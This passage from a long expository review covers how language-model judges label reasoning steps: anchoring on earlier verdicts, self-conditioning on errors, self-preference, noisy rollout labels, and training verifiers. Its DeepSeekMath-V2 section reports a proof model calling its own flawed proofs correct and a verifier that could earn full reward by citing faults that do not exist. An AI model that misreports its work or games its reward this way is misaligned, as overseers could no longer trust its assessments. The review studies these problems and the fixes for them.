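| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 0.921 | not measured separately | 0.930 |
| Arithmetic puzzles (24 Game) | 0.932 | not measured separately | 0.951 |

The developers added the labels separately only on the planning task, where they raised the score by 0.7 points. Repeated runs differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, so random sampling probably doesn't explain the gain. On the other two tasks, the developers added the labels together with worked examples from other chains, and on the planning task those examples raised the score much more than the labels did. The logic-puzzle comparison also uses two scoring methods, a vote over five samples for the prompt-only score and an average of one or two for the later score.

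In the prompt-only version, earlier labels can also influence later ones within each group of fifteen, so the experiment measures the effect of fifteen additional labels. If the prompt-only version also left out the text of the earlier steps, some of the gain may come from including that text.

A small average gain can hide a large loss after wrong labels. Suppose a right label on one step raises accuracy on the next by 2 points. With about 85% of labels right, an overall gain of 0.7 points would then mean that a wrong label lowers accuracy on the next step by almost 7 points. The experiment can't rule this out because the developers never changed a label on purpose.

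Earlier labels are also more informative about a step's role than about its correctness, because a step can only restate a result that an earlier step stated, and a model can only reject a hypothesis that it has assumed. But when the developers also showed the labels of the next fifteen steps, accuracy at labelling roles fell by 0.4 points.

### False verdicts on similar cases

As an earlier section described, Xie and Alanwar swapped earlier verdicts and showed that verdicts on unrelated items can change later ones. A more recent experiment also varied how similar the items were. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models decide refund and claim requests under a written policy. Each prompt contained three past cases with recorded decisions, which the researchers switched while keeping the facts the same.

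The experiment used 65 close calls, which were requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some of four tries and denied in others. The past cases were copies of the request with a few details changed so that they deserved either approval or denial. The table shows how often the model approved the new request. With no past cases, it approved 55.1% of the time.

| Recorded decision on all three past cases | Past cases that deserve approval | Past cases that deserve denial |
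|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by about 42 points on average, even though half of the records were then false. The effect was 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model run with its normal reasoning settings. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. A borderline request was less likely to be approved next to three that clearly qualified, possibly because it looked weaker by comparison.

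The steps of a chain are not near-copies of one another, so the 42-point effect is a poor guide to label carry-over. When Yao and colleagues used past cases from a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell to 9 points, with an interval that reached zero. The effect of the facts hardly changed, at −22 points. In another test with such cases, the recorded decisions had no measurable effect on requests that DeepSeek always denied when it saw no past cases. If labelling works similarly, carry-over should mostly affect steps the judge is already unsure about.

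One small test was closer to checking a calculation. It used 24 cases in which one piece of arithmetic settles the answer, such as counting the days since a purchase against a 14-day limit. DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time when shown no past cases, 93.8% when shown correctly decided ones and 81.2% when shown wrongly decided ones. Correct decisions seemed to help, and wrong ones did no visible harm compared with showing none. But the difference in accuracy between showing correct and wrong decisions could be anything from −1.5 to 32 points, so the test doesn't settle whether the correctness of past decisions matters.

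These past decisions came from a database rather than from the model itself, but that may matter less than expected. In a separate run, Yao and colleagues put the cases in the user's message, in the model's own earlier turn or in the output of a search tool, and the effect was between 41 and 46 points in all three places.

### A run of yes or no

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested longer histories of judgements. Twelve models were given conversations in which they appeared to have already judged 5 to 50 items, answering mostly "yes" or mostly "no". They then judged a fixed item, deciding whether some code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common answer differed from the one it gave with no history.

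In Temkit, the models shifted towards "yes" whether the history was mostly "yes" or mostly "no", although the paper describes the change as a pull towards the prevailing verdict. The score is the change in how often a model gives the answer that dominates the history. It is −0.113 for histories of mostly "no", so "no" became 11 points less common. After histories of mostly "yes", "yes" became 5 points more common, a smaller shift towards "yes" than after mostly "no". Token probabilities from two of the models, measured on the code items, also show "yes" rising after both kinds of history.

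All the earlier verdicts in this experiment were accurate, so a run of "no" verdicts was also a run of bad items, and a borderline item may look better after ten bad ones. The results for requests under the same policy fit this explanation. The recorded decisions moved the new verdict 9 points towards them and the facts moved it 22 points away, which would leave a net shift of roughly 13 points away from the earlier verdicts. Changing labels and items together can therefore hide label carry-over, or make it look like the opposite effect.

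A history of judgements shifted the models' later judgements more than a history of ordinary questions did. When Temkit replaced 50 earlier judgements, half "yes" and half "no", with factual questions such as the capital of France, the shift on code items shrank from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Conversation length alone therefore explains only part of the effect.

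Temkit also varied the order of judgements. Three models judged 21 items in one conversation, with their earlier answers still in the history. In one version the items ran from clearly good to clearly bad, and in another the good and bad items alternated. Order had some effect, as the average shift from the models' separate judgements differed between the two versions. In the sorted version, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit attributes this rise to the growing history, but a judge unaffected by its earlier answers would produce the same rise because the later items were worse.

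### A wrong earlier verdict on the same item

A judge that rechecks a reasoning chain may see the label it first gave each step. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied a similar situation by having GPT-4.1 sort 441 business messages into three categories. People had already labelled the messages, so the researchers knew the right answers.

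In one group of 219 messages, GPT-4.1 labelled 167 correctly when it saw no earlier verdict. When the prompt included a wrong earlier verdict, GPT-4.1 changed 17 of those 167 labels (10%) to match it. An older classifier had mislabelled all of the other 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these when it did not see the old label and 11% when it did.

The prompt with the old label also presented the task as a revision and gave other details, such as the attempt number. Mentioning a revision without the old label left the correction rate at 23%, so the word "revision" was not the cause. The other details could still have contributed.

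Warning the judge to disregard earlier verdicts gave mixed results. On the messages, GPT-4.1 with this warning was right 74.4% of the time whether or not it saw a wrong label. When it scored summaries from 0 to 5, a low earlier score reduced the new one by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. The reduction grew to 0.63 when the judge was asked to write an analysis before scoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant earlier verdicts out of the prompt. For a judge revising its labels, this would mean showing it the step again without the old label.

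### Errors in a model's own history

Research on how models write text suggests a possible mechanism for carry-over. Zhang and colleagues (2023) described hallucinations that "snowball". *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) summarises this as a false statement often being followed by text that agrees with it. The inherited error in the bakery chain, the total of 42, is an example.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's earlier errors affect its later answers other than by being carried forward. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

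The scoring ignores inherited errors. Suppose the true total after turn 99 is 40, but the history shows 43, and the next word is worth 5. An answer of 48 counts as correct because the model added the right number to the total it had. Even so, the models made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers in their history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue an error-filled record with more errors.

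Larger models had the same problem. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the researchers added errors. Asking the models to check their answers helped only partly, while removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before each answer, did better. In the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer to earlier answers, which may be why those answers had no effect.

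An error inside the reasoning can still mislead such models. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, took correct solutions to competition problems, removed the sentences that stated the answer directly and placed the rest at the start of a model's reasoning. In another version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 where it still appeared in the text. The model continued from there.

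| Model | Accuracy after the correct start | Accuracy after the altered start |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

These drops overstate the harm done by the false number. The correct start gives the model a large hint, since it contains most of a finished solution, and the altered start removes that hint as well as adding the error. On a benchmark that Liao and colleagues built from faulty first steps, the largest drop among eight reasoning models was 11.4%.

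The location of the error may explain why the two studies differ. Sinha and colleagues put errors in answers from earlier turns, while Liao and colleagues put them in the reasoning the model was still writing. By analogy, a reasoning judge might ignore a wrong label listed in its query but be misled by a wrong verdict in its own draft. But it may not fully ignore labels in its query. In the refund experiment, changing the recorded decisions still moved DeepSeek's decisions by 38 points with thinking switched on, compared with 55 points without thinking.

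### Why labelling might be different

Applying these results to recursive labelling requires an inference, because carry-over could be weaker for wrong labels than for wrong calculations. A wrong running total gives the model a false number to build on, whereas a wrong label leaves the chain unchanged.

Wrong labels are also hard to recognise, because a sequence such as "true, true, false, true" looks ordinary whether or not the labels are right. A judge can only tell by checking the steps. If self-conditioning happens because a model imitates earlier output that looks careless, a few wrong labels may have little effect. But a judge chooses between only two labels, so it can easily repeat the last one without checking the step.

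Some prompts instruct the judge to mark a step wrong if it depends on an earlier wrong step. The prompt in *PRISM* (2026) does this, but also instructs the judge to assess each step independently. An experimenter who changed the label on step 2 of the bakery chain would therefore have to check whether the label on step 4 changed, since that step does not use the buns. A changed label on step 3 could just mean that the judge was following its instructions.

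Khalifa and colleagues used a prompt that limits which mistakes can carry over. The judge stops as soon as it finds an incorrect step, so every earlier verdict it sees is "correct". Only a wrong acceptance can stay in its context and affect later verdicts, because a wrong rejection ends the labelling. If models tend to repeat their last verdict, this format would lead them to miss errors, but the experiments above don't measure that.

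### Judging one's own reasoning

In **self-verification**, a model judges its own reasoning chain. It might do this worse than it judges another model's chain, either because it favours its own text or because it lacks the knowledge to see its mistake. Researchers can separate these explanations by attributing the same text to different authors.

Tsui did this with planted errors. In one condition the wrong step or answer was part of the model's own unfinished reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, the same error was in the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply. A model that fixes an error only when it comes from the user evidently has the knowledge to fix it. Tsui therefore defines the *blind spot* as

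$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}.$$

A model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error but 21% after its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop in accuracy. The average for the 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, which shows that the models often had the knowledge they needed.

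Reasoning models had little or no blind spot for errors in their own output. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, reached the right answer to grade-school problems 91.6% of the time when an error was planted in its own output and 88.9% of the time when the error was planted in the user's message.

The two conditions differ in more than the apparent author, because the model starts a new reply after the user's message but has to interrupt its own reply after its own error. Tsui therefore limits the claim to the role of the text in the conversation. In self-verification, a program usually pastes the finished chain into a new user message, so even a model's own error would be in a user message, the condition where these models did better. The blind spot is more relevant to a model that checks its steps while still writing them.

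*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varied both the real and the stated author of the work being judged. The researchers chose a task that left no writing style for a judge to recognise. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then scored their own and one another's sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

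When the judges did not know which model had made a set, seven of the ten gave higher average scores to their own. Differences in quality explained much of this. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. Chae and colleagues found no remaining preference for a judge's own sets after they adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

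Judges did give higher scores to sets they were told were their own. The researchers took sets that a judge had scored about equally and told it that each was either "your own selection" or from "another language model". The average score was about 4.9 for sets described as the judge's own and 4.5 for the others, no matter who had really made them. All ten judges showed this preference.

Story ingredients can't be correct or incorrect, so this experiment can't show whether the same words would lead a judge to accept a false step. But together with the results on planted errors, it suggests that how much a judge favours a text depends more on what it is told about the author than on who wrote it. A prompt for self-verification can avoid this bias by not mentioning the author.

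### When writer and judge share an error

Hiding who wrote an answer does not help if the judge can't see what is wrong with it. Tsui also collected mathematical and factual errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When the same models saw these errors in a user's message, they corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. In the remaining cases, the model may have lacked the relevant knowledge, or had it and failed to use it. The models were replying to a message, and they might have found more errors if explicitly asked to check each step.

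Planted errors are therefore a misleading test of self-verification, because many of them are slips that the model would rarely make and could easily fix. Its own errors are mostly on steps it finds hard.

A model can miss many of its own errors even if it doesn't favour its own output. Suppose a model gets 1% of easy steps and 50% of hard steps wrong, and one step in ten is hard. It then gets 5.9% of all steps wrong. Suppose it judges its own chains by working out each step again, with the same chances of error, and always reaches the same wrong result when it fails twice. It will miss about 43% of its errors, because most of them are on hard steps, where it has a 50% chance of failing again.

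A different model would miss just as many if it found the same steps hard. If it had the same error rates but found none of the writer's hard steps hard, it would miss only about 2%. The benefit of a second model therefore depends on how much the two models' weaknesses overlap. GPT-5's trouble with Gemini's solutions on Hard2Verify suggests that using a judge from another developer doesn't guarantee a small overlap.

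A judge can also seem to favour its own output because it has trouble recognising errors. Chae and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in telling good answers from bad ones. A judge that accepts more wrong steps in its own chains than in another model's may be lenient with itself, or its own chains may contain more of the errors it can't recognise. Comparing the two sets of chains can't distinguish these explanations. Giving the judge the same chain twice, presented once as its own and once as another model's, would measure the leniency. Any errors it misses both times must have a cause other than leniency towards itself.

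## Step labels in training, correction and use

In most of the experiments so far, a wrong label could lead to more wrong labels but left the reasoning chain itself unchanged. When developers train a model on the labels or use them to decide which steps a chain keeps, a wrong label can also cause errors in the reasoning.

### How models produce labels for training

Training a process reward model takes labels on hundreds of thousands of steps, more than most developers can pay people to write. A common substitute for human labels is the *rollout*, in which a model continues the chain from a given step several times and a program counts how many continuations reach the right answer. Under the simplest rule, the program labels the step correct if at least one continuation does.

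This rule is lenient. If a mistake leaves a 5% chance of reaching the right answer, at least one of 16 continuations will succeed 56% of the time. Those that succeed may do so because the model corrects the mistake. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which covers judges for problems with images, concludes that steps with a "correct" label and a very low success rate act like steps with reversed labels.

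Rollout labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations. In *Beyond the First Error*, a Qwen model and a Llama model labelled the same 1,000 solutions with rollouts and agreed on only 79% of the steps. They agreed less on longer solutions. The method also takes a lot of computing, with about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics cards needed to label almost a million steps with eight continuations each.

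Prompting a language model to label steps is cheaper than paying people to do it. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B to look for the first error in each of 84,098 reasoning chains on subjects from law to biology. They checked 90 of the chains by hand and agreed with the model on 83% of those it had accepted and 70% of those it had rejected. They estimated that about 75% of all the chains were labelled correctly, compared with about 80% for PRM800K, a dataset labelled by people.

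The model's prompt defined each label and included the correct answer. When Zeng and colleagues removed both, their agreement with the model on the chains it had originally accepted fell from 83% to 7%, so the model must have rejected nearly all the correct chains among them. The test can't show whether the definitions or the answer mattered more, but it shows how much model-made labels can depend on the prompt.

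### Choosing which labels to trust

One way to remove bad labels is to keep only those on which two methods agree. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested this on 860,000 samples, keeping a solution only if rollouts and a prompted judge placed the error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data. A process reward model trained on the remaining data did much better on *ProcessBench* than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

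If the two methods made unrelated mistakes, the remaining labels would be far more accurate than the judge's own, so a tie is a little disappointing. The two methods may share many mistakes, or the cleaner labels may only have offset the loss of 60% of the data. The filter doesn't save labelling work either, since both methods have to label everything first.

In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) instead had experts label mainly the solutions on which their judge was most uncertain, measured by how much its answers varied over repeated checks. The experts also labelled a few solutions on which the judge always gave the same answer, in case it was consistently wrong. After several rounds of labelling and retraining, the team had more than 40,000 expert labels.

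The final 32-billion-parameter judge had an F1 of 83.1 for recognising whether a solution was sound on Wu and colleagues' own benchmark, compared with 76.3 for the larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. It had no clear lead on *ProcessBench*. Wu and colleagues also used it to check a popular set of training solutions that developers had screened only by final answer, and estimated that 7% contained flawed reasoning.

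An agreement filter may discard the solutions this approach learns most from. When methods disagree, at least one is wrong, and an expert's label shows which.

### Random and systematic mistakes

How much a wrong training label costs depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a step with certain features is correct with probability $q$, and each label is flipped at random with probability $\eta$. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* shows what happens to a judge that already predicts $q$ perfectly. The average squared gap between its prediction and the label, which determines how strongly each example pushes on the judge during training, is

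$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta.$$

For a step that is obviously right, with $q = 0.99$, randomly flipping 10% of the labels raises the expected squared difference between the label and $q$ from about 0.01 to 0.11. For a step with $q = 0.5$, it stays at 0.25. Random flips therefore add the most noise on steps where the right label was clear.

With enough data, though, random flips shouldn't change the judge's verdicts. The probability that best fits the flipped labels is $\eta + (1-2\eta)q$, which is 0.89 in the example with $q = 0.99$. The judge becomes less confident, but its predicted probability stays on the same side of 0.5 as long as $\eta < 0.5$.

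Systematic mistakes don't average out like this. If rollouts usually succeed despite a wrong step because the model later corrects it, the judge learns to accept such steps, and more data of the same kind makes it more confident in doing so. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* lowers the labels of steps whose rollouts succeeded through later self-correction. It also retrains the judge in rounds to reduce the remaining noise. Together, these changes raised average F1 for labelling steps by up to 27 percentage points.

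Models that learn to solve problems can also tolerate many wrong labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers corrupted some of the rewards that models received for their final answers. When up to 30% of the rewards were wrong, test performance in most settings stayed close to that with clean rewards. At 50%, Llama got worse, as did Qwen on graph problems, but Qwen tolerated 70% on mathematics and science. These labels were for final answers, so the same thresholds may not apply to step labels.

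### Labelling chains that correct themselves

Older training sets discard everything after the first mistake, so they rarely include a successful correction. *Beyond the First Error* tested three judges trained on such sets, using solutions with correct final answers. Some solutions had no errors, and others had errors that the model later corrected. The best judge accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones, while the worst accepted 79% and 27%. Some rejections of corrected solutions may be reasonable, because those solutions do contain wrong steps, but the test counts each solution as correct overall.

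The researchers wrote two rules for labelling the steps after a mistake:

- **Error propagation:** a step is incorrect if it builds on earlier wrong steps without correcting them or starting a new approach.
- **Error cessation:** a step is correct if it fixes the earlier mistake or starts a new approach that contains no errors.

In the bakery chain, steps 3 and 5 are incorrect under the first rule because they use the wrong number of buns. Step 6, "Wait, 3 × 5 is 15", is correct under the second rule. Neither rule clearly covers step 4, which calculates the price of the rolls. It doesn't build on the mistake, correct it or start again, so the labeller has to decide.

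A reasoning model labelled 1.7 million samples under these rules, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on them. On a test set of self-correcting solutions, the judge's F1 for single steps was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best older judge. OpenAI's o1 and human annotators labelled the test set. If they followed the same two rules, part of the new judge's lead comes from training on the same convention as the test.

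Final answers give a fairer comparison because they don't depend on any labelling convention. When each judge chose the solution it rated best out of 64 for competition problems from MATH, the new judge chose a correct solution 81.6% of the time and the best older judge 77.8%. The researchers also trained two judges on the same solutions, which contained about a million steps. The judge trained on labels made under the new rules chose a correct solution 78.6% of the time, and the one trained on rollout labels 76.0%.

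### Learning step labels from final answers

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a judge without step labels. They assume that a chain with a right answer contains no errors and that a chain with a wrong answer contains at least one. After each step $t$, the judge gives a probability $p_t$ that the chain so far contains an error. A formula combines these into one probability for the whole chain, and training adjusts the judge until this probability predicts whether the final answer is wrong.

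The obvious formula is the largest $p_t$, since one error is enough to spoil a chain. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the judge learned to wait. By the last step it could see everything, so it made its real prediction there and gave meaningless values before that. They therefore use a weighted average in which every step counts but suspicious steps count more:

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

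Suppose the judge gives a four-step chain the probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The plain average is 0.48 and the maximum is 0.90. The formula gives 0.61 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.85 with $\alpha = 0.2$. To bring the result close to 1 for a wrong chain, the judge has to raise its probabilities at several steps, not just the last. It cannot raise them at every step, because right chains often begin the same way as wrong ones.

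Jia and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under this training labels every step correctly, provided that $\alpha$ is small enough and more than a tiny share of error-free beginnings occur in correct chains. Their main experiments use $\alpha = 1$, where no step can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. This weighting is closer to a plain average than to a maximum, so the proof may not apply.

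On *ProcessBench*, the method averaged 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 38.1 for the best alternative that also learned from final answers. The researchers chose $\alpha$ using the benchmark's MATH problems. Without those problems, the averages are 37.3 and 36.2, and the alternative scores higher on both sets of olympiad-level problems. With a smaller Llama model, the method's lead is much larger, at 37.6 to 30.9.

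The method's main weakness is that training treats every chain with a right final answer as free of errors, including the bakery chain with its "3 × 5 = 18". This mistake is systematic, and it is important if about half of the right answers on Omni-MATH come from faulty chains, as an earlier section reported. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues derived the labels for whole chains from human step labels. With the best $\alpha$, the judge then nearly matched one trained on the step labels themselves, so the method can locate errors quite well when the chain labels are accurate.

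### A judge trained to reason about each step

The judges above give a score without an explanation. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to write an analysis of each step before its verdict. The judge labels steps one at a time, without seeing its earlier verdicts.

The training labels come from rollouts, with 16 continuations after each step. A simple rule accepts a step if at least one continuation succeeds. The researchers also tried rules that compare the success rate before and after the step. If a step lowers the rate from 50% to 10%, the simple rule still accepts it. A rule that requires the rate to stay above 80% of its earlier value rejects that step but accepts one that lowers the rate from 60% to 55%.

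The judge is then trained with *reinforcement learning*. It writes several analyses of the same step, and training makes the analyses whose verdict matches the label more likely. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 39.7 for a plain classifier trained on the same labels.

The two judges differ both in how they learn and in whether they reason in writing. Xiong and colleagues separated the two effects using labels from the 80% rule:

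| Judge | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, verdict only | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, written analysis | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Reinforcement learning and written analysis each add about 12 points for the larger model. Written analysis adds only 2 points for the smaller one, probably because a weak model's analysis is less reliable.

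The labels also mattered a good deal. With the rule that one success is enough, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 53.8 instead of 61.9. Xiong and colleagues also had to balance the training data so that half the labels were positive. With 56.5% positive labels, the score fell from 60.5 to 47.9 because the judge increasingly accepted whatever it was given. A slight excess of one label can therefore greatly reduce a judge's score in reinforcement learning.

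Taking the majority of eight verdicts raised the best score only from 61.9 to 64.1. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because a verdict has only two possible values. When models vote on the answer to a mathematical problem, the wrong votes usually scatter over many numbers, so the right answer can win with 40% of the votes, whereas a correct label needs more than half. Training may also have contributed. In early runs, the judge often gave the same verdict in all four of its attempts at a step, and voting can't correct an error that every attempt repeats. The researchers adjusted the training to counter this, but some of the tendency may have remained.

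### Correcting a chain with its labels

In the made-up logic problems that Kim and colleagues use, negating a false statement makes it true. A program can therefore "correct" a chain by negating every step that the judge labels false. Each step is then true if the judge labelled it correctly and false otherwise, so the share of true steps in the corrected chain equals the judge's Hamming similarity. Correction makes a chain more accurate only if that similarity is higher than the original share of true steps. A judge that is right about 74% of steps would reduce the share of true steps in a chain from 90% to 74%.

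Kim and colleagues tried this on chains that Qwen 4B had written. The model then answered each question after reading the corrected chain. The accuracies below are averages over five runs on 1,000 problems.

| Source of the labels | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.712 |
| One-shot labelling | 0.697 |
| Judge trained on the labels from veracity search | 0.730 |

Correcting the chains with one-shot labels was worse than leaving them alone. In a related test on model-written chains, with GPT-4.1's labels as the answer key, one-shot labelling got 74% of the steps right but no chain entirely right. If it did about as well here, roughly a quarter of the statements in its corrected chains were false. The loss was only 1.5 points, probably because the model could still read the original facts and ignore the chain.

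The gain from better labels is also small, at 1.8 points. Correction looks much more useful when the errors are planted. In five-hop proofs with about half of the statements negated, the trained judge's corrections raised Qwen 8B's answer accuracy from 52% to 81%. These proofs contain far more errors, and negating any wrong statement the judge finds always corrects it.

Most reasoning can't be corrected by adding "not", so on commonsense questions Kim and colleagues gave the labels to a model that rewrote the steps. Accuracy was 0.741 without rewriting, 0.749 with one-shot labels and 0.756 with labels from the trained judge. Here even poor labels didn't reduce accuracy, perhaps because a model that needlessly rewrites a correct step can replace it with another correct one. The labels improved much more than the answers did, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the rewriting model's own reasoning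 is the bottleneck.

Xiong and colleagues found a similar gap when they used their judge while a model was still writing. If the judge rejected a step, the model discarded it and tried again, up to five times. Without a judge, the 7-billion-parameter model solved an average of 57.4% of the problems in two test sets. It solved 61.5% with the plain classifier and 63.2% with the reasoning judge. The reasoning judge therefore led by 22 points on *ProcessBench* but by less than 2 points in solved problems. One reason may be that a judge can only choose among the steps the model can write.

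### A model that checks its own proofs

A model can also learn to write and judge proofs together. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier listed the faults it found, then scored the whole proof. Its reward depended on how close this score was to the experts' score.

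Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof a score of 0 earns the full reward even if the fault it reports doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, a *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. When they added its verdict to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. The meta-verifier also produced these quality ratings, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that this particular judge rates highly.

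At first, when the proof-writing model was asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found faults. Shao and colleagues changed this by rewarding accurate self-assessment. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%. The table gives the reward when the meta-verifier finds no fault with the assessment.

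| Proof | Model's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | complete | 1.00 |
| Complete | fundamentally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fundamentally flawed | fundamentally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | complete | 0 |

Admitting a fault earns more than hiding it, but finding and fixing the fault before finishing earns the most.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof receives that score. If the meta-verifier confirms no reported fault, the proof counts as complete. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels entirely, and in spot checks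 its labels agreed well with those of experts.

This rule is better than a majority vote at catching errors that few analyses find. If only 10 of 64 analyses find a real error, a majority vote accepts the proof, but the automated process can still reject it. An error that every analysis misses is a bigger problem, because the proof is then labelled complete and added to the training data. Later verifiers learn from that label, so they can keep missing the same kind of error.

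The finished model wrote many proofs, which it then checked and revised itself. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Every proof of a fully solved problem had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. For the problems it didn't fully solve, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs.

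### Checking steps with a logic solver

A logic solver is a program that determines whether a conclusion follows from a set of formulas. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, use one to check each step before a model writes the next:

1. The model writes a step with its premises, any background assumptions ("a father is a parent") and a conclusion.
2. GPT-4o-mini translates the step into formal logic.
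3. The solver adds the opposite of the conclusion to the premises. If this produces a contradiction, the conclusion follows.
4. GPT-4o-mini checks that the premises come from the problem or from accepted steps and that the assumptions are reasonable.
5. If the step passes, the program stores its conclusion as a premise for later steps. If not, the model receives a description of the fault and tries again.

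This applies verified-premise labelling while the model is still generating the chain. The model can replace a rejected step, so later steps don't lose the support they need.

The solver's verdict is reliable only if the translation is accurate. Suppose GPT-4o-mini translates the rule "only members may enter" as "all members may enter". The solver will then correctly derive that Ana, a member, may enter, although this doesn't follow from the original rule. A false background assumption can also make a bad step pass. Since the same model translates the steps and checks the premises, it may well miss its own translation errors.

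An error can also enter the chain when the retries run out. After two failed attempts at a step, the program accepts the highest-scoring candidate so that the chain can continue. If that candidate is wrong and the program stores its conclusion like any other, later steps that follow from it will pass the solver's formal check even though they inherit the error.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems. GPT-4o-mini's average answer accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. The share of problems with a right answer and every step passing the solver rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. This second increase is partly a result of the method itself, which kept requesting new steps until they passed the same kind of check. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, answer accuracy barely changed, from 81.0% to 81.1%, and 55% of its steps still did not pass.

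On a set of tax-law problems, Hu and colleagues also tried each check separately. GPT-4o-mini's check of the premises alone raised its own answer accuracy by 10.7 points, and the solver alone raised it by 12.9. For Llama 3.1 8B, the premise check raised accuracy by 11.0 points and the solver by 9.6. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore doesn't require formal logic, and some of it may come from giving the model another try.

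The researchers then trained three open models on records of these corrections to teach them to mark a bad step and go back without a solver. Llama 3.1 8B's answer accuracy rose to 68.1%, compared with 56.8% when it used the solver and 55.1% with neither the training nor the solver. But a smaller share of its steps passed the formal check than when it used the solver.

### Flags for a person to check

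A wrong label does much less harm when a person reviews it before anything changes. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician, confirmed all five. Some of the reports included counterexamples to stated theorems.

One of the five was a paper that Castillo-Ramirez co-wrote in 2023. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of one theorem described certain functions incorrectly, but judged that the theorem still seemed to hold. The co-author had independently noticed the same mistake a few months earlier.

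Five confirmed reports out of five is encouraging, but the sample is small. If only 55% of such reports were right, five in a row would be right about 5% of the time. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. If 5 of all the papers were faulty, it found them all, and if 15 were, it missed two thirds. It may well have missed some, judging by the tests Barkallah and colleagues ran on papers with known errors.

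For Castillo-Ramirez, the main advantage is that a specific objection is quick to check. If an AI reports that a lemma fails for $n = 2$ and shows why, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. A false alarm therefore takes a few minutes to dismiss. When the AI reports nothing, the reader still doesn't know whether the paper is correct.
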